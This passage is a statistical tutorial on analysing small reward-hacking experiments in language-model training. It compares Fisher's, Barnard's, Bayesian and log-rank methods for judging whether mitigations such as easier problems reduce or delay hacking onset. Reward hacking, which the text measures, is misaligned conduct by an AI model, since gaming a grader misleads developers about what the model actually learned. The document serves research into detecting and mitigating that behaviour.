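Yates replied that Berkson's error rates were averaged over totals that did not occur, including some that could never have given a significant result. He blamed the fixed 5% threshold, so he wanted researchers to report the actual p-value. Barnard argued in 1989 that researchers could instead choose the threshold to suit the total, in which case Fisher's test no longer looks conservative. Graham Upton had compared 22 tests in 1982 and advised against Fisher's, but Barnard's argument persuaded him to support it.

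These arguments answer different questions, so a researcher can accept both. Yates's bet shows that 0.042 is a poor measure of how surprising the 10–6 result is once we know that 16 of the 20 runs hacked. Berkson's figures show that someone who accepts a false-positive rate of up to 5% can use a more powerful test than Fisher's.

The unconditional approach suits training runs better than it suits most medical data. A researcher can train the same recipe again with new seeds as often as the budget allows, and the number of hacked runs would vary each time, as Barnard's calculation assumes. Fisher objected that long-run error rates are imaginary because nobody can really repeat an experiment under identical conditions, but this objection applies less to training runs.

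Keer also sets out a stronger argument for fixing the total, from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. Under the sharp null hypothesis, each seed would end the same way in either arm, so the total is fixed for the seeds in the experiment and Fisher's test is the right one for them. It would be incoherent to conclude that the problems matter for some seed without concluding that they matter for any of the seeds tried. This argument is persuasive if the seed determines the outcome, but often it doesn't, since two runs with the same seed can end differently.

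Barnard's test can also mislead if its calculation doesn't account for how the experiment came about. Routledge described a study of six fish tanks, three of them treated with ozone. Fish died in all three untreated tanks and in none of the treated ones. The one-sided p-values are 0.05 by Fisher's test and 0.016 by Barnard's. But the experimenters would have repeated the study if the total number of tanks with deaths had made a significant result impossible. That made a total of three more likely than Barnard's calculation assumes, so the 0.016 was too low. The same problem arises when someone sees no hacking in either arm, widens the loophole and starts again. Fisher's p-value remains valid after this kind of restart, because it depends only on how the hacked runs divide between the arms once the total is known.

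Many statisticians therefore still use the test that its inventor abandoned. Its guarantee holds whatever one thinks of the philosophy, provided the design was fixed in advance. Suissa and Shuster added that its p-value is easier to explain. It is the highest probability of a result at least this extreme if the researcher repeated the experiment and the mitigation did nothing. The worst case once took too long to compute, but this is now rarely a problem.

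### How much power the other tests add

Baas, Racah and colleagues (2026), in *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests*, used a computer search to choose which results a test should call significant. The search maximizes power, averaged over all pairs of true rates in which the treatment helps, while keeping the false-positive rate within the threshold at every common rate. They compared the resulting test with Fisher's and with refined versions of two unconditional tests, one that orders results by the pooled score statistic and one that orders them by the mid-p value. The refinement takes the worst case only over common rates that are plausible given the data, and adds a small penalty to the p-value to compensate for excluding the other rates.

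For ten per arm and a one-sided threshold of 2.5%, the figures translate into hacking rates as follows:

| True hacking rates | Power of Fisher's test | Power of each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 51% without the mitigation, 1% with it | 60% | 80% |
| 95% without the mitigation, 39% with it | 65% | 81% |

Averaged over all pairs of rates, the gain over Fisher's test is 9.8 percentage points. With ten runs per arm, the same results are significant under the computer search as under the two simpler tests. These are the results significant under Fisher's test plus the six listed earlier, from 4–0 to 10–6.

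The average gain shrinks to 4.7 points with 25 runs per arm, 3.1 with 50 and 1.1 with 150. At these sizes the unconditional tests also begin to differ in power. The computer-optimised test is usually the most powerful, but with 25 or 50 runs per arm another test is more powerful for some pairs of true rates. The largest gain in the comparison, 35 points, occurs with very unequal arms of 16 baseline runs and 4 treated ones. When the true hacking rates are 71% and 1%, Fisher's test has 47% power and the others have 82%.

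Yates would not have been persuaded by these numbers. With ten runs per arm, Barnard's test at a threshold of 0.05 counts exactly the same results as significant as Fisher's test does at 0.14. The extra power comes entirely from including results that are weaker evidence by Fisher's test. That is useful for a researcher who wants a false-positive rate of about 5% and is currently getting 1.3%, but the data are no more informative under one test than the other.

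Fisher's test is still the usual choice. In July 2026, Baas and colleagues searched a registry of clinical trials and found that about 2,300 analyses used it, between a quarter and a third of those comparing two groups on a yes-or-no or categorical outcome.

With any exact test, an extra run can reduce power. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with an unconditional test, restated here for training runs. If seven of seven runs hack in one arm and five of nine in the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.0496. Adding an eighth run to the first arm raises the p-value to 0.051 if that run hacks and to 0.172 if it does not. With true hacking rates of 90% and 40%, the extra run lowers the test's power from 62% to 54%. One-sided Fisher's tests can behave in the same way. Calculating the power for the exact numbers of runs under consideration is therefore safer than assuming that one more must help.

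### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't measure how much the easy problems helped. The observed difference in hacking rates is 40 percentage points, but its confidence intervals are wide.

Fay and Hunsberger describe the *melded interval*, which agrees with Fisher's test. It combines the beta distributions that underlie the usual exact interval for a single rate. The lower limit uses a low estimate for the hard arm, Beta(10, 1), and a high one for the easy arm, Beta(7, 4). A random draw from the first minus a random draw from the second falls below −4 points 2.5% of the time, so the lower limit is −4 points. The upper limit uses a high estimate for the hard arm, which is 100% because every run hacked, and a low one for the easy arm, Beta(6, 5). The 2.5th percentile of Beta(6, 5) is 26%, so the upper limit is 100 − 26 = 74 points. As a check, the difference used for the lower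 limit falls below zero 4.3% of the time, which is Fisher's one-sided p-value. There is no complete proof that melded intervals always contain the true difference at least 95% of the time, but extensive calculations support it.

To get a confidence interval that agrees with Barnard's test, one can repeat the test for true differences other than zero and keep every difference that the test does not reject. With the score-statistic ordering and 2.5% in each direction, the interval runs from about 2 to 76 percentage points.

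The two intervals are almost the same, but one just includes zero and the other just excludes it, so the p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05. Under either interval, easier problems might have almost no effect on how often runs hack, or they might prevent three-quarters of runs from hacking. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish these possibilities, and the choice of test makes little difference to that uncertainty.

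### Naming the test before the runs finish

A researcher who calculates all four p-values for the 10–6 result can make a reasonable case for reporting either 0.087 or 0.042. But if the researcher chooses between them after seeing them, the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed. The same happens when a researcher chooses between a one-sided and a two-sided test after seeing the results.

Barnard's view requires choosing the test before seeing the results, because a long-run error rate describes a procedure that the researcher would have followed whatever the outcome. Fisher's view relies less on error rates, but it is compatible with choosing in advance, since naming Fisher's test beforehand does not change its p-value. For two arms of equal size, Boschloo's test is a reasonable main analysis because its p-value is never larger than Fisher's and it keeps the same guaranteed limit on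 the false positive rate. Fisher's test is safer if the researcher might restart or redesign the experiment depending on how many runs hack.

Anyone who analyses published counts, such as those for easy and hard problems, already knows the result, so they should report both p-values. In a new experiment, the researcher should specify the test and how it orders the possible results before any runs finish.

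## Three of five against none of five as a Bayesian comparison

Fisher's and Barnard's tests differ in which unobserved results they count. A Bayesian comparison uses only the observed result, so it avoids that choice and does not depend on the rule for stopping the experiment, but the researcher must choose a prior for the two hacking rates.

With ten runs, the prior matters a lot. When three of five baseline runs hack and none of five treated runs do, the most common prior gives a 97% probability that the treated rate is lower, provided the rates differ at all. A sceptical but reasonable prior gives 76%.

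### The calculation with uniform priors

Suppose that before the experiment we consider every hacking rate from 0% to 100% equally likely in each arm, and that knowing one arm's rate would not change our beliefs about the other's. These assumptions are called *independent uniform priors*.

If the baseline arm's true hacking rate is θ, the probability that three particular runs hack and the other two stay clean is θ³(1 − θ)². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, and the prior is flat, so the posterior is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)².

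This is a beta distribution. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a / (a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each hacked run adds one to a, and each clean run adds one to b:

- The baseline arm, with three hacked and two clean runs, has the posterior Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 4/7, or 57%.
- The treated arm, with no hacked and five clean runs, has the posterior Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 1/7, or 14%.

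To find the probability that the mitigation made hacking more common, start with a fixed baseline rate x. Under Beta(1, 6), the treated rate exceeds x with probability (1 − x)⁶. The baseline posterior has density 60x³(1 − x)², so the average of (1 − x)⁶ over it is

∫ 60x³(1 − x)⁸ dx = 60 × 3! × 8! / 12! = 60 / 1,980 = 1/33.

The probability that the treated rate is lower is therefore 32/33, or 97%.

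Under the same posteriors, the mean reduction is 4/7 − 1/7 = 3/7, or 43 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from −2 to 80 points, meaning that the true reduction lies in that range with 95% probability if the prior is right.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the uniform prior for small evaluations of language models. They simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no results and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Intervals from the usual formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, contained it too rarely. For none of five, that formula gives an interval of zero width at 0%, while the Bayesian interval runs from 0.4% to 46%. The Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, even with three results, partly because the main simulation drew its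 true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes.

In *What is the Bayesian counterpart to the so-called Fisher exact test?*, Gelman (2009) also favours analysing the difference between two independent rates. He calls Fisher's test "an exact solution to a problem you'll never see", because the test treats the total as fixed.

### The probability that the mitigation does nothing

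The 97% figure assumes that the two rates differ. A prior spread smoothly over all pairs of rates gives exact equality zero probability, and no amount of data can raise it. That assumption is reasonable if every mitigation has some effect, however small, but some may have none. For example, a penalty for suspicious responses does nothing if the detector never fires.

To allow for this, the researcher can compare two hypotheses with a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

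**If the rates differ**, each has its own uniform prior. Every count from 0 to 5 is then equally likely in each arm, so the probability of three hacked baseline runs and no hacked treated runs is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

**If the rates are equal**, all ten runs share one rate, which has a uniform prior. Every number of hacking runs from 0 to 10 is then equally likely, so the probability of exactly three is 1/11. Given three, the probability that all of them are in the baseline arm is 10/120, or 1/12, as in Fisher's test. The probability of the observed result is therefore 1/11 × 1/12 = 1/132.

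The Bayes factor for a difference is 132/36, or 3.67. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the rates are equal is 1 / (1 + 3.67), or 21%.

The 97% is the probability that the mitigation reduces hacking if it has any effect, and the 21% is the probability that it has no effect. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) distinguishes testing the direction of an effect from testing whether it exists. Combining the two results gives a 76% probability that the mitigation reduces hacking (0.79 × 0.97, using unrounded values), a 2% probability that it increases hacking, and a 21% probability that it does nothing.

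A researcher who ruled out harm before the experiment can compare "the treated rate is lower" with "the rates are equal". If the rates differ, the probability that the treated rate is lower was 1/2 before the data and 32/33 after. Multiplying the Bayes factor of 11/3 by the ratio of these probabilities raises it to 11/3 × (32/33) / (1/2) = 64/9, or 7.1. At even prior odds, the probability that the mitigation does nothing falls to 12%. As with a one-sided test, choosing this version after seeing which arm did better is misleading.

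A common convention treats a Bayes factor from 1 to 3 as weak evidence, from 3 to 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong, so 3.7 and 7.1 are both moderate.

The 21% happens to be close to Fisher's two-sided p-value of 0.167, but the two can differ widely in larger samples. Berger and Delampady (1987) give an example with 50 observations in which the p-value is 0.05 and the posterior probability of no effect is 52%. In their table, the posterior probability is 5 to 50 times the p-value.

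### The prior behind Fisher's p-value

The uniform-prior result of 1/33 is also a Fisher p-value for slightly different data. Howard (1998) gives the formula in *The 2 × 2 Table*. With uniform priors, the probability that the treated rate is higher equals Fisher's one-sided p-value computed after adding one hacked run to the baseline arm and one clean run to the treated arm. Here that means four of six against none of six, with a p-value of 15/495, or 1/33.

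In 1969 the statistician Patricia Altham found the prior that gives Fisher's p-value for the actual data. It is easiest to describe with imagined runs. A uniform prior has the same effect on the posterior as one imagined hacked run and one imagined clean run in each arm. Altham's prior keeps only the two that count against the mitigation:

- one imagined clean run in the baseline arm, which gives the posterior Beta(3, 3);
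- one imagined hacked run in the treated arm, which gives the posterior Beta(1, 5).

For a fixed baseline rate x, the treated rate is now higher with probability (1 − x)⁵. Averaging this over Beta(3, 3) gives

∫ 30x²(1 − x)⁷ dx = 30 × 2! × 7! / 10! = 30/360 = 1/12.

This is 0.083, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value. The probability that the treated rate is lower is 11/12, or 92%.

Someone who reads 1 − p as the probability that a mitigation works is therefore using a prior weighted against the mitigation. The prior is also *improper*, meaning its total probability is infinite, so it could not describe anyone's beliefs before they see the data.

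Agresti and Hitchcock (2005) report another result from Altham, which holds for a family of priors that treat the arms alike, including the uniform prior. Under these priors, the posterior probability that the treatment does not help is always below Fisher's one-sided p-value, but by no more than the probability of the observed table under the null hypothesis. Here the gap is 0.083 − 0.030 = 0.053, within the limit of 0.083. Some statisticians take this to mean that Fisher's test is too cautious. Howard argues instead that the uniform prior is not cautious enough, because it treats the two arms as unrelated.

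### Why the two arms should share information

Suppose hundreds of earlier runs have shown that the baseline hacking rate is 80%. A researcher has a new mitigation but has not yet trained a model with it. Under independent uniform priors, the hacking rate with the mitigation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so there is already an 80% probability that the mitigation reduces hacking. If the baseline rate were 10%, there would be a 90% probability that the mitigation increases hacking. Howard makes the same argument about the share of English and Scottish cattle infected with a virus.

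Both conclusions are unreasonable for training runs. The two arms usually share a starting model, problems, grader and loophole. If the baseline model finds the loophole easily, the treated model probably will too unless the mitigation prevents it. Learning the baseline rate should therefore move our estimate of the treated rate towards it.

Howard's solution is a *dependent prior* on the log odds of each arm's hacking rate θ, ln(θ / (1 − θ)). The log odds are 0 for a rate of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. The treated arm's log odds follow a normal distribution centred on the baseline arm's log odds, with standard deviation σ. Howard suggests σ = 1 as a standard. With that value, if the baseline rate is 50%, the treated rate has a 95% probability of being between 12% and 88%. If the baseline rate is 80%, the range is 36% to 97%.

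This mild assumption has a large effect in small samples. For three of three against none of three, the probability that the treated rate is not lower is 1.4% with independent uniform priors and 9.5% with Howard's standard prior. Fisher's one-sided p-value is 5.0%, between the two. The 9.5% also depends on σ, falling to 1.9% if σ is 2 and rising to 23.5% if σ is ½. In larger samples the two priors give much closer results. For 30 of 100 against 20 of 100, the probability is 5.2% with uniform priors and 5.9% with Howard's prior, and Fisher's p-value is 7.1%.

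Under Howard's standard prior, three of five against none of five gives a probability of about 89% that the treated rate is lower. With σ = ½, the probability is about 76%.

### The logit-transformation test

Howard's prior gives the probability that one arm's rate is higher than the other's, but not a Bayes factor. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, recommend a related test that gives both. It places a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the average of the two arms' log odds. Under the hypothesis that the rates are equal, the difference in log odds is fixed at zero. Under the hypothesis that they differ, the difference has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which is also 1 by default.

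Statisticians call this the *logit-transformation* approach because "logit" is another name for log odds. There is no simple formula for the Bayes factor, so a computer must average the probability of the data over the prior. For three of five against none of five, the results are:

| Prior | Bayes factor for a difference | Probability of no difference, at even prior odds | Probability that the treated rate is lower, if the rates differ |
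|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform | 3.7 | 21% | 97% |
| Logit, σ = 2 | 2.6 | 27% | 96% |
| Logit, σ = 1 | 1.7 | 37% | 89% |
| Logit, σ = ½ | 1.2 | 45% | 76% |

With σ = ½, the prior gives a 95% probability that the mitigation changes the odds of hacking by a factor of less than 2.7 in either direction. With σ = 1 the factor is 7, and with σ = 2 it is 50. A researcher who doubts that mitigations have large effects would choose a small σ. The ten runs would then do little to change that researcher's mind, because we would expect almost the same results from a small effect as from no effect.

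Dablander and colleagues compared the independent uniform and logit approaches on 39 tests from 32 articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. None of the tests had found a significant difference between two proportions. The median Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 12.30 with independent uniform priors, which counts as strong evidence, but only 4.79 with the logit approach.

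The disagreement was greatest when both proportions were close to 0% or 100%. In one trial, 15 of 493 women lost a pregnancy under one treatment for high blood pressure and 13 of 488 under another. The Bayes factor for no difference was 12.30 with independent priors and 1.17 with the logit approach. The two methods favoured opposite conclusions in a large trial of aspirin, where 26 of 11,034 people on placebo and 10 of 11,037 on aspirin had fatal heart attacks. Independent priors favoured no difference by a factor of 19.78, while the logit approach favoured a difference by a factor of 5.36.

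Independent uniform priors produce these results because they make large differences likely even when one rate is tiny. If one arm's rate is close to zero, the other arm's expected rate is still 50%. When the second rate also turns out to be tiny, the data fit the hypothesis of a difference poorly, so the comparison favors no difference. A prior on the difference in log-odds makes smaller differences likely when rates are extreme, because the same shift in log-odds that moves a rate from 50% to 73% moves a rate of 1% only to 2.7%.

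The scale used to measure the difference between the arms matters more here than the dependence between them. Dablander and colleagues also tried a prior that linked the two rates but measured their difference in percentage points. It produced the same pattern as independent priors, although stronger links made the Bayes factors smaller.

The same problem arises if none of the five runs in either arm hacks. With independent uniform priors, this result has probability 1/36 if the rates differ and 1/11 if they are equal, so the Bayes factor is 36/11, or 3.3, in favour of no difference. A reader could take this as moderate evidence that the mitigation does not work, even though there was no hacking for it to prevent. The logit approach with σ = 1 gives a Bayes factor of about 1.15, which is almost no evidence either way.

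In the medical data, the choice of prior hardly affected the posterior distribution of the difference, because most trials were large enough for the data to outweigh the prior. But with five runs per arm, the probability that the treated rate is lower ranges from 76% to 97% in the table above, depending on the prior.

### The case for independent priors

The default logit prior can understate the evidence for mitigations that work very well. Suppose all five baseline runs hack and none of the five treated runs do. With independent uniform priors, this result has probability 1/36 if the rates differ and 5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2,772 if they are equal, which gives a Bayes factor of 77. With the default logit prior, the Bayes factor is only about 6. A researcher who initially gave the mitigation a 10% chance of having any effect would then be 90% sure of a difference under the uniform priors, but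 only 40% sure under the logit prior.

Most people would find this result more convincing than a Bayes factor of 6 suggests. The factor is low because the default prior treats very large effects as rare. In Howard's version with σ = 1, if the baseline rate is 50%, the treated rate has only about a 1 in 600 chance of being below 5%. Under a uniform prior the chance is 1 in 20. Some mitigations target the exact loophole a model would exploit, so near-total success is not so unlikely. Setting σ = 2 raises the Bayes factor for the perfect split to about 36, but the logit approach then no longer links the two rates, which was the reason for using it.

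Independent priors are also simple. Anyone can check the 32/33 with a few factorials, and the prior is easy to explain to someone who doesn't know what log odds are. Irons and Cinelli (2023), in *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments*, agree that simplicity is the main advantage of independent priors, but they think independence is often not credible. They also criticise the logit approach because odds ratios are hard to understand, which makes it hard to choose σ sensibly.

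A prior can also be judged by how often its intervals contain the truth over many experiments. Agresti and Hitchcock describe work by Agresti and Yongyi Min, who found that very spread-out priors are best if the intervals should cover the truth at the stated rate whatever the true rates are. Agresti and Min considered even the uniform prior too informative in many cases and recommended the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), for each arm. For three of five against none of five, this prior gives a 98.5% probability that the treated rate is lower.

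Irons and Cinelli propose a compromise that links the arms but still has an exact formula. In terms of training runs, it uses three quantities:

- *b*, the baseline hacking rate;
- *e*, the probability that the mitigation prevents hacking in a run that would otherwise have hacked;
- *s*, the probability that it causes hacking in a run that would otherwise have stayed clean.

The treated rate is then (1 − e) × b + s × (1 − b). Their default prior is uniform for *b* and gives *e* and *s* a mean of 30% each. For three of five against none of five, the Bayes factor for a difference is 2.6, which is between the uniform and default logit results. At even prior odds, the probability of no difference is 28%. If the researcher is sure that the mitigation never causes hacking and considers every value of *e* equally likely, the Bayes factor is 6.9.

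This method makes the prior easier to discuss, because a researcher can ask colleagues how often they expect a mitigation to stop a run from hacking. It is a more natural choice than the logit approach for most small comparisons of training runs. Independent uniform priors are still a useful simple reference, as long as readers also see a more cautious result.

### Reporting a Bayesian comparison

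The most useful result to report is the posterior distribution of the difference between the hacking rates, with its mean and a 95% credible interval. It shows how large the benefit might be, which a Bayes factor does not. A Bayes factor is worth adding if the mitigation might have no effect at all. The report should then state the prior used for the hypothesis that the rates differ, because the Bayes factor depends on how large a difference that prior makes likely.

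The researcher should write down the prior before the runs finish, for the same reason they should choose a statistical test in advance. Someone who tries several priors and reports only the most favourable one can raise the result from 76% to 98.5% using the same data.

No single prior will satisfy every reader, so Howard recommends showing results for several. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) goes further and plots the Bayes factor against a range of priors. Such a plot can show where widening the prior stops strengthening the evidence for a mitigation. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) explains that a narrow prior gives large effects little probability, while a wide one allows for them. But an extremely wide prior spreads its probability over enormous effects that the data contradict. For three of five against none of five, the Bayes factor rises from 1.2 to 2.6 as σ increases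 from ½ to 2, but it would eventually fall below 1 if σ kept increasing.

A team that has already tested many mitigations can base σ on how much those mitigations changed the odds of hacking. Howard mentions researchers who estimated σ from 12 related data sets. Estimating σ from earlier experiments is better than using a default, provided those experiments include the mitigations that failed.

A sceptic might also give a 90% prior probability to the mitigation doing nothing. The prior odds are then 9 to 1, and a Bayes factor of 3.7 reduces them to 9 to 3.7. That leaves a 71% probability that the mitigation does nothing, or 84% with the default logit prior.

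A short report could read: "Three of five baseline runs and none of five treated runs hacked. With independent uniform priors, we estimate that the mitigation reduced the hacking rate by 43 percentage points (95% credible interval −2 to 80). Assuming the mitigation had some effect, the probability that it reduced the rate is 97%. With a sceptical prior that makes large effects unlikely (logit approach, σ = ½), that probability is 76%."

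## Runs that hack later: log-rank tests on onset steps

Fisher's test, Barnard's test and the Bayesian comparisons use only the number of runs that hacked in each arm, so a run that hacks at step 60 counts the same as one that hacks at step 390. The *log-rank test* uses the order in which the runs hacked, and it can include runs that never did. It is the usual tool in medical research for comparing how long patients survive under two treatments.

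The log-rank test is most useful when many runs in both arms hack, because a mitigation might delay hacking without changing how many runs hack. If no treated run hacks, onset steps add nothing to Fisher's test, although the p-value that most software prints can make it look as if they do.

### One onset at a time

Suppose three of five baseline runs hack, at steps 120, 190 and 260. The other two baseline runs and all five treated runs reach step 400 without hacking.

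At each onset, the test uses the *risk set*, which is all the runs that had not yet hacked. If the mitigation does nothing, every run in the risk set is equally likely to hack next, so the probability that the next run to hack is a baseline run equals the baseline arm's share of the risk set.

| Onset step | Unhacked baseline runs | Unhacked treated runs | Expected baseline onsets | Observed baseline onsets | Variance |
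|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5 | 5 | 5/10 = 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 190 | 4 | 5 | 4/9 = 0.444 | 1 | 0.247 |
| 260 | 3 | 5 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1 | 0.234 |
| Total | | | 1.319 | 3 | 0.731 |

Each variance is e(1 − e), where e is the expected number in that row. The log-rank statistic is the observed total minus the expected total, V = 3 − 1.319 = 1.681. Dividing it by its standard error gives Z = 1.681 / √0.731 = 1.97. If Z followed a normal distribution, the two-sided p-value would be 0.049.

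Vandin, Papoutsaki and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-wide Studies*, give the general formula. In terms of training runs, it is

V = Σ (bⱼ − dⱼ × Bⱼ / Rⱼ)

where the sum covers every step j with an onset. At that step, bⱼ baseline runs and dⱼ runs in total hack, out of a risk set of Rⱼ runs that includes Bⱼ baseline runs. A censored run stays in the risk set until it ends and then drops out.

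The formula does not include the onset steps themselves, so onsets at steps 20, 30 and 40 would give the same Z as onsets at 120, 190 and 260. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) explains that the test relies on the order of the events and needs no assumption about how event times are distributed.

### Why 0.049 is wrong

The exact p-value for this result is 0.167, the same as Fisher's, and comes from the same shuffle of the arm labels. Of the 252 possible assignments, 21 put all three hacked runs in the baseline arm, giving a V of 1.68, and another 21 put all three in the treated arm, giving a V of −1.68. In the remaining 210, V is between −0.68 and 0.68. The p-value is therefore 42/252.

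The normal approximation fails because V can take only a few values when there are three onsets. A normal curve puts about 5% of its probability beyond ±1.97, but V takes one of its two most extreme values in 16.7% of the shuffles. Whenever exactly three of ten runs hack, a researcher who relies on the approximation has a false-positive rate of 16.7% instead of the intended 5%.

The onset steps make no difference because only baseline runs hacked, so there are no onsets in the treated arm to compare with theirs. Multiplying the three expected values in the table gives 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12, or 0.083, which is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

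### When the order of onsets matters

Suppose all ten runs hack, but every treated run hacks later than every baseline run. Fisher's p-value is 1 because all five runs in each arm hack. The exact log-rank p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, because only one of the 252 possible assignments puts the five earliest onsets in the baseline arm and only one puts them all in the treated arm.

Most experiments will fall between these extremes. Suppose four of five baseline runs hack, and two of five treated runs hack later. Fisher's p-value is 0.524. For the log-rank test, V is 2.03, and 20 of the 252 assignments give a value at least as far from zero, so the exact p-value is 0.079. If the two treated runs had hacked before any of the baseline runs, the log-rank p-value would also have been 0.524.

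| Hacked runs, baseline against treated | Order of onsets | Fisher | Exact log-rank | Approximate log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 | baseline only | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.049 |
| 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 | baseline only | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 4 of 5 against 2 of 5 | all baseline onsets first | 0.524 | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| 5 of 5 against 5 of 5 | all baseline onsets first | 1 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

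The approximate p-value is too small in every row. The error is worst when all the early onsets are in one arm, which is the result a researcher testing a mitigation hopes to see.

A computer can list every assignment of runs to arms for experiments of this size. With ten runs per arm, there are 184,756 assignments, and listing them takes a few seconds. Vandin and colleagues note that the standard log-rank routines in SAS and R use the normal approximation, so a researcher has to request the exact test or write a short program to list the assignments.

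### Is a delay a success?

If all five baseline runs hack, the exact log-rank p-value is 0.008 whether the five treated runs never hack or all hack after the last baseline run does. Once the last baseline run has hacked, the risk set contains only treated runs, so their onsets don't affect V. We therefore can't tell from a small log-rank p-value whether the mitigation prevented hacking or only postponed it.

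Delaying reward hacking may be enough. If a company plans to train for 300 steps and the mitigation moves the typical onset from step 100 to step 500, most of its models will finish training without hacking. A delay also gives developers more time to notice the first hacks and close the loophole, and more checkpoints from before the hacking began to go back to.

A delay helps little if training will continue well past the new onset. It can also be a side effect of slower learning. Halving the size of each update might double the time before a model hacks, but it might also double the time the model needs to learn to program. Researchers can check for this by comparing how many problems the treated and baseline models solve honestly just before their respective onsets. If the treated models do no better, the mitigation has probably just slowed training.

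It also helps to record the step of the first successful hack along with the onset step. When Wong and colleagues gave partial reward for passing some of the tests, onset came slightly later, though the difference was not statistically significant. The models found the loophole no later than they did without partial reward, so the extra time came between the first hack and onset. A mitigation that makes the loophole harder to find would instead delay the first hack, and it might fail completely if the model already knew about the loophole.

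### The 70-step delay on easier problems

Wong and colleagues compared training on hard and easy problems. Without monitoring, all ten runs hacked on the hard problems and six of ten hacked on the easy ones. Hacking also began an average of 70 steps later on the easy problems (p < 0.001).

The paper does not name the test behind this p-value or explain how the average accounts for runs that never hacked. It is also unclear which runs the average covers, since the accompanying figure shows runs with two kinds of monitor as well as runs without one.

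If the average covers only the unmonitored runs, a rough calculation suggests that it leaves out the four clean ones. In the 2025 version of the environment, hacking took hold after roughly 80 to 100 steps, so suppose the average on the hard problems was step 100. A 70-step delay would then put the average on the easy problems at step 170. If that average counted the four clean runs as step 400, the six hacked runs would have to average about step 17, which is far too early to be plausible.

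The counts alone barely constrain the exact log-rank p-value. If all ten hard-problem runs hacked before any of the easy-problem runs, the p-value would be 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. If the six easy-problem runs hacked first, it would be about 0.5. A p-value below 0.001 is quite possible, but readers would need the 16 onset steps to check it. Any paper that reports a delay could easily list them.

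The number of runs that hacked fell from ten to six, but the four clean runs might just have needed more than 400 steps to start hacking. Wong and colleagues tested this by extending the easy-problem runs to 800 steps. Each model's hacking rate changed only marginally and the average did not change, so they concluded that easier problems prevent some hacking rather than only delaying it. The unmonitored hard-problem runs needed no extension because all ten had already hacked.

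The extension is useful evidence, but it depends on only four clean runs. Even if each had a 50% chance of starting to hack between steps 400 and 800, all four would stay clean 6% of the time. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, may also have been too low during the extension. The original runs used a cosine schedule, which normally lowers the learning rate towards zero by the last planned step, and Wong and colleagues do not say what rate they used for the extra 400 steps. If it was close to zero, the models could hardly have changed, and their stable hacking rates would be weak evidence about the effect of further training.

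Under the same schedule, delaying a hack could be enough to prevent it. If a mitigation keeps a model from finding the loophole until the updates are small, the hack may not have time to spread. That result wouldn't show whether the mitigation would work in a longer run with a slower schedule.

The delay came with some benefit. Among the runs that hacked, models trained on the easy problems performed better after training than those trained on the hard ones, by an average of 4% (p = 0.03). Wong and colleagues measured performance with the loophole disabled, so the difference reflects honest solutions.

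### Averaging only the runs that hacked

The average onset step among hacked runs can show a delay where there is none, or hide a real benefit. Suppose five seeds would hack at steps 80, 120, 160, 240 and 300 without a mitigation, for an average of 180. The mitigation prevents hacking in two of these runs and has no effect on the other three.

- If it prevents the two latest onsets, the average over the remaining hacked runs falls to 120. The mitigation appears to make hacking start 60 steps earlier.
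- If it prevents the two earliest onsets, the average rises to 233. The mitigation appears to delay hacking by 53 steps, although it did not delay any run that still hacked.

The mitigation affects which runs enter the average. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable as a whole, but not the hacked runs within them. The 70-step delay on easier problems could therefore be too long or too short, depending on when the four clean runs would have hacked on hard problems.

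The *restricted mean time to onset* avoids this by including every run. It is the average number of steps before hacking within a fixed window, such as the first 400 steps. If every run lasts the full 400 steps, we can calculate it by recording each clean run as 400 and taking the ordinary average. The result would underestimate the true mean time to onset, but it correctly measures how many of the first 400 steps were free of established hacking on average.

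In the example above, the restricted mean is 180 steps without the mitigation. It rises to 232 if the mitigation prevents the two latest onsets, and to 300 if it prevents the two earliest. Both increases are improvements, and the second is larger because preventing an early onset adds more steps without hacking.

For the published case, suppose again that the hard-problem runs hacked at step 100 on average, and that the six easy-problem runs that hacked did so at step 170 on average. The restricted mean on easy problems would be 0.6 × 170 + 0.4 × 400 = 262 steps. The gain would then be 162 steps instead of 70, because it would also count the four runs that never hacked, at 400 steps each.

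The restricted mean still combines delay with prevention. A gain of 100 steps could mean that every run hacked 100 steps later, or that most runs hacked at the usual time and a few never did. A report should therefore give the number of runs that hacked alongside the restricted mean.

The usual significance test for a difference in restricted means is even less reliable in small experiments than the approximate log-rank test. With baseline onsets at steps 120, 190 and 260, the restricted means are 274 steps for the baseline arm and 400 for the treated arm. The standard formula estimates each arm's uncertainty from the spread of its own results. All five treated runs have the value 400, so the formula gives that arm's mean a standard error of zero. The test then gives Z = 126 / 50.1 = 2.52 and p = 0.012. Shuffling the arm labels gives p = 0.167 again.

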